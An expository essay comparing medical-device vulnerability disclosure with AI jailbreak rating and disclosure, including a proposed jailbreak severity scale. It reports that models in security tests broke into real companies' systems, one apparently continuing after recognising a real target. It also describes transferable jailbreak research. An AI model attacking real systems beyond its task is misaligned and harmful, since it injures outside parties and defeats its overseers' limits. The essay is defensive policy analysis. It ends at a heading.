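Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the US government's order led it to suspend Claude Fable 5. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes.

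**Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 requires output that is expert-level or saves experts a lot of time, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score falls if many of the model's answers are wrong and only an expert can pick out the correct ones, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

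**Breadth** is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A jailbreak that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth.

**Ease of weaponization** is how little effort it takes to get from knowing the jailbreak to running an attack. This axis concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking. A jailbreak could be hard to use but still give an expert hacker a lot of help.

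**Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if it is public and easy and works on everything. Otherwise, the scorer adds up the four scores, including any zeros on the other axes, and the total determines a provisional level.

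At the end, the scorer may use judgment to raise the provisional level but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something very dangerous in itself, such as a hard-to-find flaw in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open finding.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behavior across many hacking tasks is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that gets the model to produce a harmless, textbook example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is rated CJS-0 because tutorials already contain it.

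Because of the discoverability axis, a jailbreak may get a lower score if a researcher reports it privately than if they post it online. That is fair as a measure of the danger today, but a developer that used the score to plan repairs would hurry less when the researcher had behaved well. CVSS avoids this by leaving the circulation of attack code out of its base score. CJS could avoid it by publishing two levels, one for the present danger and one for the danger if the technique leaked.

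### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, software that many programs use to record their activity. The flaw let attackers run almost any code on an affected system. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, about 10 percent of all digital assets were vulnerable, and the flaw has a CVSS score of 10.

Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak gets a serious rating. Anthropic then imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

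Log4Shell still scores 10 on CVSS because CVSS rates the flaw in the software, while CJS rates the jailbreak that helped someone find it. A hospital with a vulnerable copy of Log4j in an old device is still in danger, but the jailbreak hasn't added to it.

Anthropic uses a moving baseline because it wants to measure the risk a jailbreak adds. It also wants its models to help defenders, who need to find flaws in their own software before they can fix them. If many models can find a particular flaw, blocking one model mostly inconveniences defenders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, similarly argues in a report that a cyber capability considered advanced today may later be routine defensive practice.

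This argument works well when the baseline is a scanner, but less well when it is a competitor's badly protected model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. If a cheaply jailbroken Grok counts as an available tool, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that produced the same output would score zero, and one careless developer could lower the severity scores of everyone else's flaws. Anthropic's draft compares jailbreaks with "publicly deployed resources" and widely available models, which leaves unclear whether jailbroken models count. A safer rule would count only what a model does with its safeguards working. Open-weight models would have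 to be an exception, since anyone can remove their safeguards and the developer can't restore them.

### Whether two scorers would agree

A manufacturer usually scores a device flaw together with the government coordinator. Coley and Chase recommend scoring in a group that includes people who understand the device's engineering, its use in hospitals and its effects on patients. Scorers still often disagree. The FDA summary compares ICS-CERT's answers for medical device flaws with those in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue. The two sets of answers matched completely for only about 37 percent of the flaws, and differed on two or more metrics for about 40 percent. The scorers agreed 95 percent of the time on whether an attack required a user to do something, but only 66 percent on the effect on confidentiality.

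The rubric appears to help scorers agree. In three trials, two teams at the same manufacturer independently scored the same flaw, and each time they chose the same severity band, with scores no more than 0.8 apart. But colleagues who know the same product should find it easier to agree than two agencies that don't. The trials also did not test whether a manufacturer would agree with an outside researcher, which is the more common dispute in disclosure.

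Anthropic's draft reports no test of agreement between CJS scorers. Agreement may be harder than with CVSS, because a scorer has to know what every other widely available tool can do, and that changes from month to month. Two people could give the same jailbreak different levels because they scored it six months apart. A CJS level should therefore come with a date and a list of the tools the scorer used for comparison.

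The scores are also used differently. For a device, a safety flag in the rubric can lead to a hazard analysis, which helps the manufacturer decide whether it must report the flaw to the FDA and whether the risk counts as controlled. Manufacturers in the trials also found the environmental metrics useful for showing hospitals how much a compensating control would lower the score. Anthropic presents CJS mainly as a common language for developers and governments. That would have been useful in June 2026, but a common language doesn't by itself set a deadline for fixing a CJS-3.

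### Letting the developer keep score

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade reports about their own models, often by rubrics that outsiders can't see. One company might put a finding in its top category that another might consider minor. Developers also have a reason to grade low, because they like to advertise how well their models survive outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS as a step toward a shared standard. They also want an independent expert to hear appeals. A developer that overruled the expert would need approval from its leadership and would have to include the case in published statistics.

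Anthropic's rule against lowering a score deals with part of this problem, because a developer can't calculate a CJS-3 and then reduce it to a CJS-1. But the developer can still choose low scores on the axes, and capability gain matters most because a zero there ends the process. Anthropic told Pliny that some of the disputed outputs were general information already available to the public, which is the kind of argument that would lead to a zero. The argument may have been correct, but Anthropic was assessing its own model.

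Under the MITRE rubric, analysts must assume the worst when they don't know an answer, so a manufacturer gains nothing by failing to investigate. CJS could adapt this remedy by requiring developers to name a tool that does the same thing before they score capability gain as zero. Outsiders could then try the tool.

The work may already be moving beyond one company. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. Capability gains, scope and ease of deployment seem very similar to three of Anthropic's axes. Although the companies would still be writing the scale that grades their own products, sharing one would make their scores comparable and make it easier to spot a developer that underrated its own flaws.

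### Biological and chemical jailbreaks, and poisoning

There doesn't yet seem to be an agreed scale as detailed as CJS for rating a single biological or chemical jailbreak. A 2025 safeguards report by Anthropic describes the most worrying kind, which gets detailed, accurate and comprehensive answers to most questions in a field, but it doesn't rank the other kinds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that a single attempt will break a model's chemical or biological safeguards, such as 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. FAR.AI's leaderboard gives the cost of an attack. Both rate models rather than individual jailbreaks, so neither can help a developer decide which of two reported jailbreaks to fix first.

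The nearest equivalent is the 0-to-10 scale in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which combines the number of models and vendors a jailbreak affects, the range of subjects it works on and the danger of its output. One of its tests is a weighted checklist for signs of anthrax weapons content, and a jailbreak qualifies for a bounty if the answer scores 70 percent or more. This is quick and consistent, but an answer could contain every item on the list and still have an error that makes it useless. Testers can check a cyberattack by running it on a spare computer, but a weapon recipe has to go to the same cleared experts as a disputed report.

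A biological or chemical scale would also need to define capability gain differently. CJS gives its highest score for help to experts, because novices can already download hacking tools. With biological weapons, a jailbreak that guides a novice through the whole process may be more dangerous than one that saves an expert a week. The scale should therefore consider who benefits and how many of the necessary steps the answers cover. The baseline also needs care, because defenders can use other models to find and fix software flaws, but there is no equivalent benefit when other models can help with a nerve agent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest drawing on existing standards, such as BioTIER in biosecurity, and publishing enough detail for a specialist to apply the rubric. Some details would have to stay private, as with a bounty's test questions.

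Data poisoning seems to have no comparable scale either, and CJS would be a poor substitute because half of it concerns how people obtain and use a prompt. A poisoning scale would need to cover what the backdoor makes the model do, how reliably the trigger works, whether an innocent user could set it off by accident, and how many models were trained on the same data. The score would depend heavily on where people use the model. Yellow stickers that make a program mistake dogs for cats are a nuisance on a photo website, but a similar backdoor in a program that reads X-rays could hide a tumor. MITRE's approach would therefore work better here than Anthropic's. Scorers would rate the flaw separately for each use and assume the worst about any model whose training data nobody has checked.

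## Deadlines, and flaws shared by many vendors

A disclosure deadline commits the vendor to a date, whereas a severity score only ranks a flaw against the others in the vendor's queue. The finder or coordinator announces that it will publish the flaw after a set number of days, usually whether or not there is a fix.

### The usual deadlines

Without a deadline, the vendor decides how long the embargo lasts, and it has reasons to prolong it. Repairs cost money, advisories are embarrassing, and customers can't complain about a flaw they don't know about. Billy Rios waited almost a year for an advisory on Hospira's painkiller pump, and it appeared only after another researcher had published. A deadline fixed in advance also means the two sides don't have to argue in every case about whether the vendor has had enough time. The drawback is that some flaws become public before users have a patch.

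CERT/CC gives vendors 45 days before disclosing a flaw publicly, even if they have no patch or workaround. It introduced this rule in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000), and the rule remains in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. CERT/CC may change the date if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the repair requires a change to an established technical standard. Vendors can also negotiate the date. CERT/CC's advice to vendors says the 45 days start with its first attempt to contact them, so ignoring the email doesn't delay the deadline.

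Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor fixes it in time, the team allows another 30 days for users to install the patch (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy* describes an earlier version of the policy, which took effect in January 2020. If a fix turned out to be incomplete, the team would add the details to its existing report, which might already be public, and the vendor would get no new deadline.

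In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of giving the public some notice at the start as well. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor, the product and the date when the 90 days run out, but no technical details. Announcing the trial for the team, Willis (2025) explained that much of its recent work was on chipsets and other components that companies build into their own products. When a chipmaker fixes a flaw, users are still exposed until the product's manufacturer adopts the fix and they install it, and early notice lets the manufacturer prepare.

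Schneier had mixed feelings about the change. A notice without details could worry users who can do nothing yet, and it shows attackers which product to examine. But the hint is vague. An October 30, 2026 entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* list names only Apple's "macOS Frameworks", with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

FDA guidance also gives medical device makers 30 days to tell customers about a serious flaw and 60 days to fix it.

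### Whether publication speeds up patches

The best-known evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010), which combined records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. Publication made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment.

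Publication can shorten the wait for a patch considerably. If vendors each had a 1 percent chance of releasing their patch on any given day, half of the patches would be out after 69 days. If publication raised that daily chance to 2.5 percent, half would be out after 28 days.

Vendors also moved faster on severe flaws and on flaws that CERT/CC had disclosed. The second result suggests that a coordinator adds pressure of its own, but CERT/CC may have picked the flaws that vendors would have taken most seriously anyway. This selection problem affects the whole study, because nobody chose at random which flaws to publish. The study also covers ordinary software from more than fifteen years ago, and it measures the effect of publication more directly than the effect of a threat to publish.

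Project Zero's own record is closer to a test of whether the threat works. By the time of the 2020 policy, vendors were fixing 97.7 percent of the flaws it reported within 90 days. The record has no comparison group, and a letter from Google probably gets more attention than one from an independent researcher. Still, the figure shows that most software vendors can meet a 90-day deadline when they believe it will be enforced.

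Device makers may not be able to respond to the same pressure. A software company can send out a patch the day it is ready, but a device maker also has to show that the new software doesn't harm patients, and may have no practical way to install it. In 2016, for example, Johnson & Johnson cooperated in handling a flawed insulin pump and still took much longer than 90 days.

### The Animas OneTouch Ping

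The OneTouch Ping, an insulin pump made by the Johnson & Johnson company Animas, came with a wireless remote control so that patients could order a dose without reaching for the pump under their clothes. Jay Radcliffe, by then at the security firm Rapid7, found that the remote and the pump did not encrypt their messages. An attacker within range could imitate the remote and give the patient insulin.

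Rapid7's *R7-2016-07* (2016) includes a timeline of the disclosure. CERT/CC's *Animas OneTouch Ping insulin pump contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2016) and Finkle's Reuters report, *Insulin Pump Vulnerable to Hacking*, add details about the last weeks.

| Date in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 14 | Rapid7 tries several email addresses to reach the company |
| April 21 | Rapid7 sends Animas the details |
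| April 25 | Animas starts its complaint-handling process |
| May 6 | Rapid7 clarifies the details |
| May 9 | Rapid7 reports to CERT/CC, which notifies Johnson & Johnson the same day |
| June 16 | CERT/CC assigns CVE numbers |
| July to September | Animas and Rapid7 work on confirming the flaws |
| September 21 | Animas provides its advice for reducing the risk |
| September 27 | Johnson & Johnson's statement to CERT/CC rules out a software update |
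| October 3 | Johnson & Johnson sends letters to doctors and about 114,000 patients in the US and Canada |
| October 4 | Rapid7 and CERT/CC publish |

Experts told Finkle they believed this was the first time a manufacturer had sent patients such a warning about a cybersecurity flaw. Johnson & Johnson had reviewed the matter with the FDA before sending the letter. Its technicians had repeated the attack from up to 25 feet away, and in the letter the company called the chance of a real attack "extremely low". Rapid7 also thought widespread attacks were unlikely, but it believed that someone with amateur radio equipment and a high enough position could attack from a kilometer or more away.

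CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would have ended on June 23, and a 90-day deadline counted from April 21 would have ended on July 20. Publication came 166 days after Animas received the details. Radcliffe did not object to the wait. In a note to patients, he argued that vendors, regulators and researchers need time to work through such complicated devices because haste could put a patient's life at risk.

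He had a good point about haste, but the company did not produce a patch in that time. It recommended settings the pump already had, which let patients turn off its radio, limit the insulin it would deliver, or make it vibrate before a dose so that they could cancel it. Patients could have used any of these in April had they known. But a warning without advice might have frightened some of them into giving up their pumps, which Radcliffe considered the greater danger, so the company needed time to confirm the attack and agree its advice with the FDA. Five and a half months still seems long for advice that is largely to read the owner's booklet. The letters were well timed, since the company sent them the day before everyone else could read about the flaw.

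A year later, Johnson & Johnson's *Animas Corporation to Close Operations and Exit Insulin Pump Market* (2017) announced that Animas would stop making insulin pumps.

### URGENT/11 and SweynTooth

The Animas flaw involved one manufacturer, which could determine whether its pumps were affected. That is harder when the flaw is in a component, because a pump maker writes only some of the software in its pumps and licenses the rest from suppliers, who may have licensed parts of it from other companies.

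On July 29, 2019, Armis, a company that monitors connected devices, published 11 flaws under the name URGENT/11. The flaws were in IPnet, the code that handled network traffic in VxWorks, an operating system for equipment such as patient monitors and factory controllers. Armis had told Wind River, the owner of VxWorks, about the flaws, and Wind River prepared patches for its customers.

Armis then found the same flaws in a hospital infusion pump that did not run VxWorks. A Swedish company called Interpeak had written IPnet and licensed it to several makers of operating systems before Wind River bought Interpeak in 2006. Some manufacturers were still using those licensed copies without support, and Wind River's patches did not fix them. On October 1 the FDA warned that versions of six operating systems might contain the code. Manufacturers had by then identified an imaging system, an infusion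 pump and an anesthesia machine as vulnerable, and the FDA expected more.

SweynTooth was a set of about a dozen flaws in software for Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link that many small devices use. Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design published the flaws in February 2020. Someone within radio range could crash or freeze a device, and one flaw let an attacker bypass its security. The software came from seven chipmakers, whom the researchers had told privately before publishing. The chipmakers' customers included device manufacturers and companies that built the chips into modules for resale. In March, while manufacturers were still checking whether their products were affected, the FDA named the chipmakers and warned that pacemakers, glucose monitors and insulin pumps might be.

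Neither warning could give hospitals a full list of affected device models, because nobody knew the whole supply chain. The finders knew who had written the code, and each supplier knew its own customers. A manufacturer with an up-to-date list of the components in each product could have checked in an afternoon whether its devices were affected. Manufacturers using old copies of IPnet had to search for it, sometimes in software they had bought as a finished package.

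### How long the medical cases took

| Case | Start of the count | Public advisory | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospira PCA3 pump | Rios's report to the government, May 2014 | ICS-CERT, May 5, 2015 | About 350 |
| Animas OneTouch Ping | Details sent to Animas, April 21, 2016 | Rapid7 and CERT/CC, October 4, 2016 | 166 |
| St. Jude home monitor | Muddy Waters' public report, August 25, 2016 | FDA and ICS-CERT, January 9, 2017 | 137 |
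| URGENT/11 | Armis's publication, July 29, 2019 | FDA, October 1, 2019 | 64 |
| SweynTooth | Researchers' publication, February 2020 | FDA, March 3, 2020 | About 20 |

Only the Hospira and Animas counts start with a private report. In the other cases the flaw was already public, so the count measures how long hospitals and patients waited for the authorities' medical advice. The counts therefore don't show that disclosure got faster.

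The delays had different causes. Hospira took little interest in the researcher's concerns, and no one held it to a deadline. Animas cooperated, but confirming the flaws and agreeing on the advice took months. St. Jude denied the allegations, so the regulators had to investigate them. With URGENT/11, it was hard to find out which products contained the code. The FDA was quicker with SweynTooth partly because it issued its warning before manufacturers had finished checking, which seems the better practice when the flaw is already public.

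A 90-day deadline would have helped most in the Hospira case. It would not have helped St. Jude's patients, who learned of the flaw on the first day, and it would have helped little at a hospital whose supplier didn't know what was in its own pump.

### Jailbreaks that work on several models

In 2021, two Cambridge researchers, Boucher and Anderson, reported a flaw to 19 suppliers, an unusually large number, and set an embargo of 99 days. They had found a way to hide malicious changes in program code with invisible characters, so that a human reviewer and a computer would read the same file differently. The attack, which they called Trojan Source, affected most programming languages and many code editors. All 19 suppliers acknowledged the report, but only nine committed to a patch.

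*Talking Trojan* (2022) compares this with the response to a similar trick that the same researchers had reported against machine learning systems that process language. Vendors did less about that one. This is an early sign that vendors would treat the same kind of flaw less seriously in a machine learning system than in ordinary software, though AI companies have since set up security teams and bug bounties.

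A jailbreak can affect several vendors even though they share no code. Developers train their models on much of the same public text and teach them to refuse in similar ways, so the models may have similar weaknesses. The reader who asked one library's chatbot for a quiz and got a murderer's name would naturally try the same request at another library, whose chatbot runs on a different company's model.

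In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang, Carlini and colleagues used a computer search to find text that broke the safeguards of open models, then tried it on commercial models that they could not inspect. It worked on GPT-3.5 in up to about 88 percent of cases, but on Claude 2 in only about 2 percent. Those models are long out of date, and developers now put safety classifiers around their models as well, but the results still show that a jailbreak can be an emergency for one developer and barely affect another.

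A component list would not show which models are vulnerable, so someone has to test the jailbreak on each one. This is far easier than tracing IPnet through a hospital, and a tester with the right accounts could check the leading models in a day. The obstacle is getting the jailbreak to the other developers. Longpre and colleagues found that companies seldom pass reports on, and a bounty agreement may prevent the finder from sharing it.

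The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement that lets its members share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to use it routinely, for example by pooling collections of jailbreaks to train better safeguards, as carmakers share crash data for autonomous vehicles. They also ask the members to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether or how quickly a jailbreak reported to one member reaches the others. The agreement also doesn't help developers outside the group.

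### Irregular's four clients

In 2026 four AI developers had to disclose that their models had broken into real companies' computer systems during security tests. The problem came from the same supplier in all four cases, and it was neither a jailbreak nor data poisoning.

Irregular, a firm that tests how well models can hack, ran exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but a setup mistake left the test machines online. In some tests, the fictional company also shared its name with a real one. The models used basic methods such as guessing passwords. The earliest of these break-ins was in April 2026, and Google's was in May.

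| Developer | How it learned of the problem | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Found it in its own test records on July 23 and 24 | July 30 |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | Irregular told it in late July | August 5 |
| Google | Irregular told it in late July | September 18 |

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four developers in late July. But Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a separate break-in at Hugging Face, and that it notified Irregular itself on July 27. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later (OpenAI, 2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party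 company during testing*. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed its three break-ins the day the Wall Street Journal reported them.

Google would have comfortably met a 90-day deadline counted from July 27, but would have missed a 45-day one by eight days. But these deadlines exist to give vendors time for repairs. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Irregular had already said on August 7 that there were "no current open issues". If that was true, staying silent for another six weeks did not protect anyone from attack.

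The companies that the models had broken into needed to be told privately and within days. Anthropic tried to reach all three of its models' victims on July 27. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusion. Google says its security team also contacted the affected organizations.

The public's main loss was an accurate picture of what had happened. Constantin points out that four developers losing control of four models would be evidence of what AI can do, whereas one badly configured test environment is a supplier management problem. That is largely right, although some of the models' behavior was worrying in itself. Anthropic says its Opus 4.7 model recognized that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Irregular's other clients also had reason to want the full picture, but the firm declined to tell Martin whether any more of them were affected.

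Unlike Wind River, Irregular knew who all its clients were. It could have issued a single advisory in early August giving the cause, the dates and the number of clients affected, and each developer could have added its own account. But if all four had needed to agree on the timing, Anthropic might not have published its report, which urged other developers to check their own records, until September. A joint advisory therefore needs a date that no single company can postpone.

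### What the deadline should measure for a hosted model

For a pump or an operating system, the disclosure period ends when the vendor releases a patch. A company that runs its own model can act much sooner. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws in one business day, and a developer can often block a reported jailbreak within days by updating its safety classifier. Keeping the flaw secret for 90 days would be far too long for that kind of repair. But if a slightly reworded jailbreak works the following week, the underlying weakness remains, and 90 days might not be enough to fix it.

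A deadline for jailbreaks should therefore depend on whether the technique still works, not on whether the developer has changed something. At the deadline, the finder or coordinator would run the original jailbreak and a set of reworded versions against the live system. The retest needs more attempts than the original confirmation did, because a partly blocked jailbreak may succeed only rarely. If a jailbreak works once in a hundred attempts on average, 20 attempts have only an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while 300 have a 95 percent chance.

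There could be two deadlines. The first, perhaps a week or two after the report, would be for blocking the known method and warning other developers. The second, after about three months, would be for the retest. Publishing the retest results would also help settle whether such repairs take as long as Google expects, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute.

Project Zero's rule on incomplete fixes would be useful for jailbreaks. A developer that blocks only the exact wording in a report should not get a new embargo each time somebody changes a sentence. The rule should allow disclosure only of the jailbreak's existence and severity, not the working prompt. CERT/CC's exception for changes to technical standards is a reasonable precedent for cases where a proper fix requires retraining the model. The developer could have more time if it explained why it needed it and limited the danger in the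 meantime.

If a jailbreak affects several developers, the disclosure deadline should run from the same day for all of them. One developer may fix the flaw in three days while another needs two months, and publishing as soon as the first fix is ready could expose the other developer's users. For an open-weight model, an embargo would never end if it had to last until every downloaded copy was safe.

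### Whether coordinators can keep up

Contacting several developers, keeping a common date and repeating the tests would add to coordinators' already heavy workload. In September 2026 CISA announced that it would end the weekly bulletin of new vulnerabilities it had published since 2004. Geller (2026), in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*, describes an "AI-fueled avalanche of bug reports" behind the change. CISA now wants organizations to rank flaws by risk. Its July rules for federal agencies base repair deadlines on criteria such as whether a system is reachable from the internet and whether attackers can automate the attack.

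CISA may still be coping with individual reports even though it ended the bulletin, which only listed flaws that were already public and available from the CVE list. Capacity is still a concern, because CERT/CC may turn down a valid report for lack of time or staff, and tools such as FLARE-AI will make reports easier to send. Shared flaws also add work, since a report affecting 20 vendors requires 20 conversations.

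A backlog would weaken the deadline too. CERT/CC's 45 days start when it first tries to contact the vendor, so the time a report spends waiting at CERT/CC doesn't count. In the Animas case, CERT/CC notified Johnson & Johnson the same day it heard from Rapid7. But if a report sat unread for two months, the 45-day deadline would end more than 100 days after the finder sent it. Coordinators could prevent this by counting from the day they receive the report, or by telling the finder within a week if they can't take it.

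CISA's criteria would not help much in sorting jailbreaks. Almost every hosted model is reachable from the internet, and a script can send a jailbreak thousands of times, so nearly every jailbreak would look urgent. It would be more useful to reserve coordinators for work that only they can do. Developers can handle jailbreaks that affect only their own model, and coordinators can take those that work on several models or that a developer has ignored.

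Coordinators could also automate the first check. Confirming a flaw in a pump requires having the pump, but a computer can test a reported jailbreak on ten models overnight and discard the report if the jailbreak fails on all of them. This would remove many worthless AI-written reports before anyone had to read them. Coordinators would need test accounts that the developers promise not to suspend, and money for the computing, which the developers could reasonably provide.

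## How much to publish, and how to warn those affected

A deadline sets when a flaw becomes public, but the finder still has to decide how much to reveal. In 2008, a team of computer scientists and a heart specialist had to decide this for the first published radio attack on an implantable defibrillator.

### The first radio attack on a defibrillator

In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008) tested a Medtronic defibrillator that went on sale in the United States in 2003. The implant was on a bench and held invented patient records. Its radio messages were unencrypted, so the team could read the patient's name, diagnosis and heart signals using a radio controlled by an ordinary computer. They could also change the settings that determine when the implant shocks the heart, and make it deliver a shock on command. They found evidence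 that an attacker could drain the battery by keeping the implant communicating.

All of this worked from a few centimeters away. The team did not test longer distances, so the experiments didn't establish an attacker's maximum range. Kevin Fu, one of the researchers, told the trade magazine SC Media that the attack took "a fairly skilled team" and had worked only at close range in a laboratory (*Pacemakers vulnerable to attack*).

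Halperin and colleagues named the implant model, listed what an attacker could do to it and explained in part how they had decoded its signals. They withheld details that would have made the paper a guide for attackers. Because health is so personal, they also didn't describe how someone might attack a particular victim, as security papers usually do. For each weakness they suggested a defense or a direction for one. One prototype sounded an alarm to warn the patient of suspicious radio contact and drew its power from the radio signal instead of the implant's battery.

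The researchers told patients that implants had saved countless lives and that they knew of nobody harmed by an attack on one. Scientific American's *Heart-Stopper* reported that they also stressed that patients were not in imminent danger. Medtronic's spokesman was less careful, telling patients not to worry because the industry had taken strong measures against remote changes to device settings, even though the team had just made such changes. Patients had good reason to stay calm, and the researchers explained it better than the manufacturer did.

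### Full detail, partial detail or a bare warning

A finder can publish a working method, describe the flaw without the method, or announce only that a flaw exists.

| What the finder publishes | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full detail | They can reproduce the flaw, test the fix and look for similar flaws | A method that works on anyone who hasn't installed the fix |
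| Partial detail: the product, the effect and the remedy | They can tell whether they are exposed and protect themselves | A good idea of where to look |
| A bare warning | They can prepare, but can't check the claim | The knowledge that there is something to find |

Publishing full details is easiest to justify when nobody depends on the flawed product. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic said that neither attack affected any system in use.

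Matthew Green, the cryptographer who tested the St. Jude attack, explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) how this detail helps other researchers. Anyone can run the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours and see that it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a more subtle gain in speed, so running it proves less. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

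A warning that doesn't name the affected product can alarm too many people. While Jay Radcliffe kept the maker of his insulin pump secret, everyone with a wireless pump had reason to worry and couldn't find out whether theirs was affected. Naming the models considerably reduced the number of people who had reason to worry and helped attackers only slightly.

### How the FDA came to warn patients

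The FDA usually tells patients with a vulnerable device that its medical benefits outweigh the security risk. For example, when flaws in several Medtronic heart devices became public in 2019, the agency told patients to keep using them as usual but watch for signs of an attack, according to Citeline's *Heartburn*. This is normally good advice, because the patient's illness is certain while an attack is only hypothetical. The FDA has advised differently when users had a safer alternative, as hospitals did with the Symbiq pump.

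Deciding when and how to warn patients has been harder. In 2017 patients, doctors, manufacturers, the FDA and the FBI met to discuss warnings about heart implants. The Heart Rhythm Society (2018) published a statement from the meeting on when and how to notify patients, whom to notify and what to discuss.

In September 2019 the FDA put similar questions to its Patient Engagement Advisory Committee. Citeline's *Let's Talk About Cybersecurity* reported that the agency wanted to alert patients without causing panic. Since 2013 it had issued safety communications about eight device security concerns, usually once a software update was available. The agency's main difficulty, according to *CDRH Committee Discusses Challenges in Communicating Cybersecurity Concerns* (Brennan, 2019), was that nobody knows the odds that someone will attack a pacemaker, whereas a warning about a drug can give the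 odds of a side effect. The FDA had no formula for estimating the risk of harm to patients from a security flaw, so patients and doctors had little basis for deciding whether an update was worth its own medical risks.

The committee did not agree on when a warning should be issued. One member, Rajiv Rimal, thought the FDA should not wait until the risks were known. Another, Bennet Dunlap, wanted it to disclose any known risk, especially before a patient received an implant. Others thought this should depend on the type of device.

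Dunlap's suggestion has a practical advantage, because a patient who hears about a flaw before surgery can choose a different device. But *Connected Medical Technology and Cybersecurity Informed Consent* (Tully, Coravos and colleagues, 2020) found that consent discussions largely left out cybersecurity.

The FDA's *Best Practices for Communicating Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities to Patients* (October 2021) recommends warning patients as early as possible, particularly when a flaw may threaten their safety. It is not formal guidance, so manufacturers don't have to follow it. The warning should put the danger and the recommended action near the top, and make clear whether the action removes the risk or only reduces it. If patients don't need to do anything, the sender should tell them, because they may otherwise think the instructions were left out by mistake.

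The FDA also wants warnings to include what is still unknown. It prefers "no known exploits at this time" to "no exploits", because a manufacturer often cannot detect an attack. It advises against giving patients a CVSS score without explaining what it means for their safety.

A sample notice about a fictional insulin pump explains in a few sentences that a stranger nearby could change the dose, then tells patients to update the pump and to call their doctor if its settings change unexpectedly. It also lists the symptoms of dangerously high and low blood sugar, which would help a patient whatever caused the problem. According to the Health Sector Coordinating Council (2023), an industry body, earlier warnings were mostly written for security staff, and many health workers lacked the knowledge to explain them to patients.

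### How patients respond

Some of the FDA's advice came from testing messages on members of the public. They preferred short notices and tended to mistake the name of a flaw for the name of a device. Someone told about "SweynTooth" might look for that word on their pump, fail to find it and conclude they were safe. The tests did not show what patients do after a real warning.

After the St. Jude warnings, 25 percent of patients in one study received the software update at their next clinic visit, according to *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*. The figure probably reflects doctors' decisions as well as patients'.

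*Patient informed consent, ethical and legal considerations*, a 2024 paper on heart implants, suggests that patients will take the threat seriously only after a real attack becomes public, and none had at the time. If that is right, indifference may be a bigger problem for officials than panic.

Patients may also dislike the remedy. Denning, Borning and colleagues, a team that included two researchers who had worked on the 2008 defibrillator attack, showed 13 people with heart implants mock-ups of eight security systems. Patients did not want some of the systems that would have worked technically. The group was small and the interviews were about protections, not warnings, but the results are a good reason to ask patients about a security measure before recommending it.

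### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

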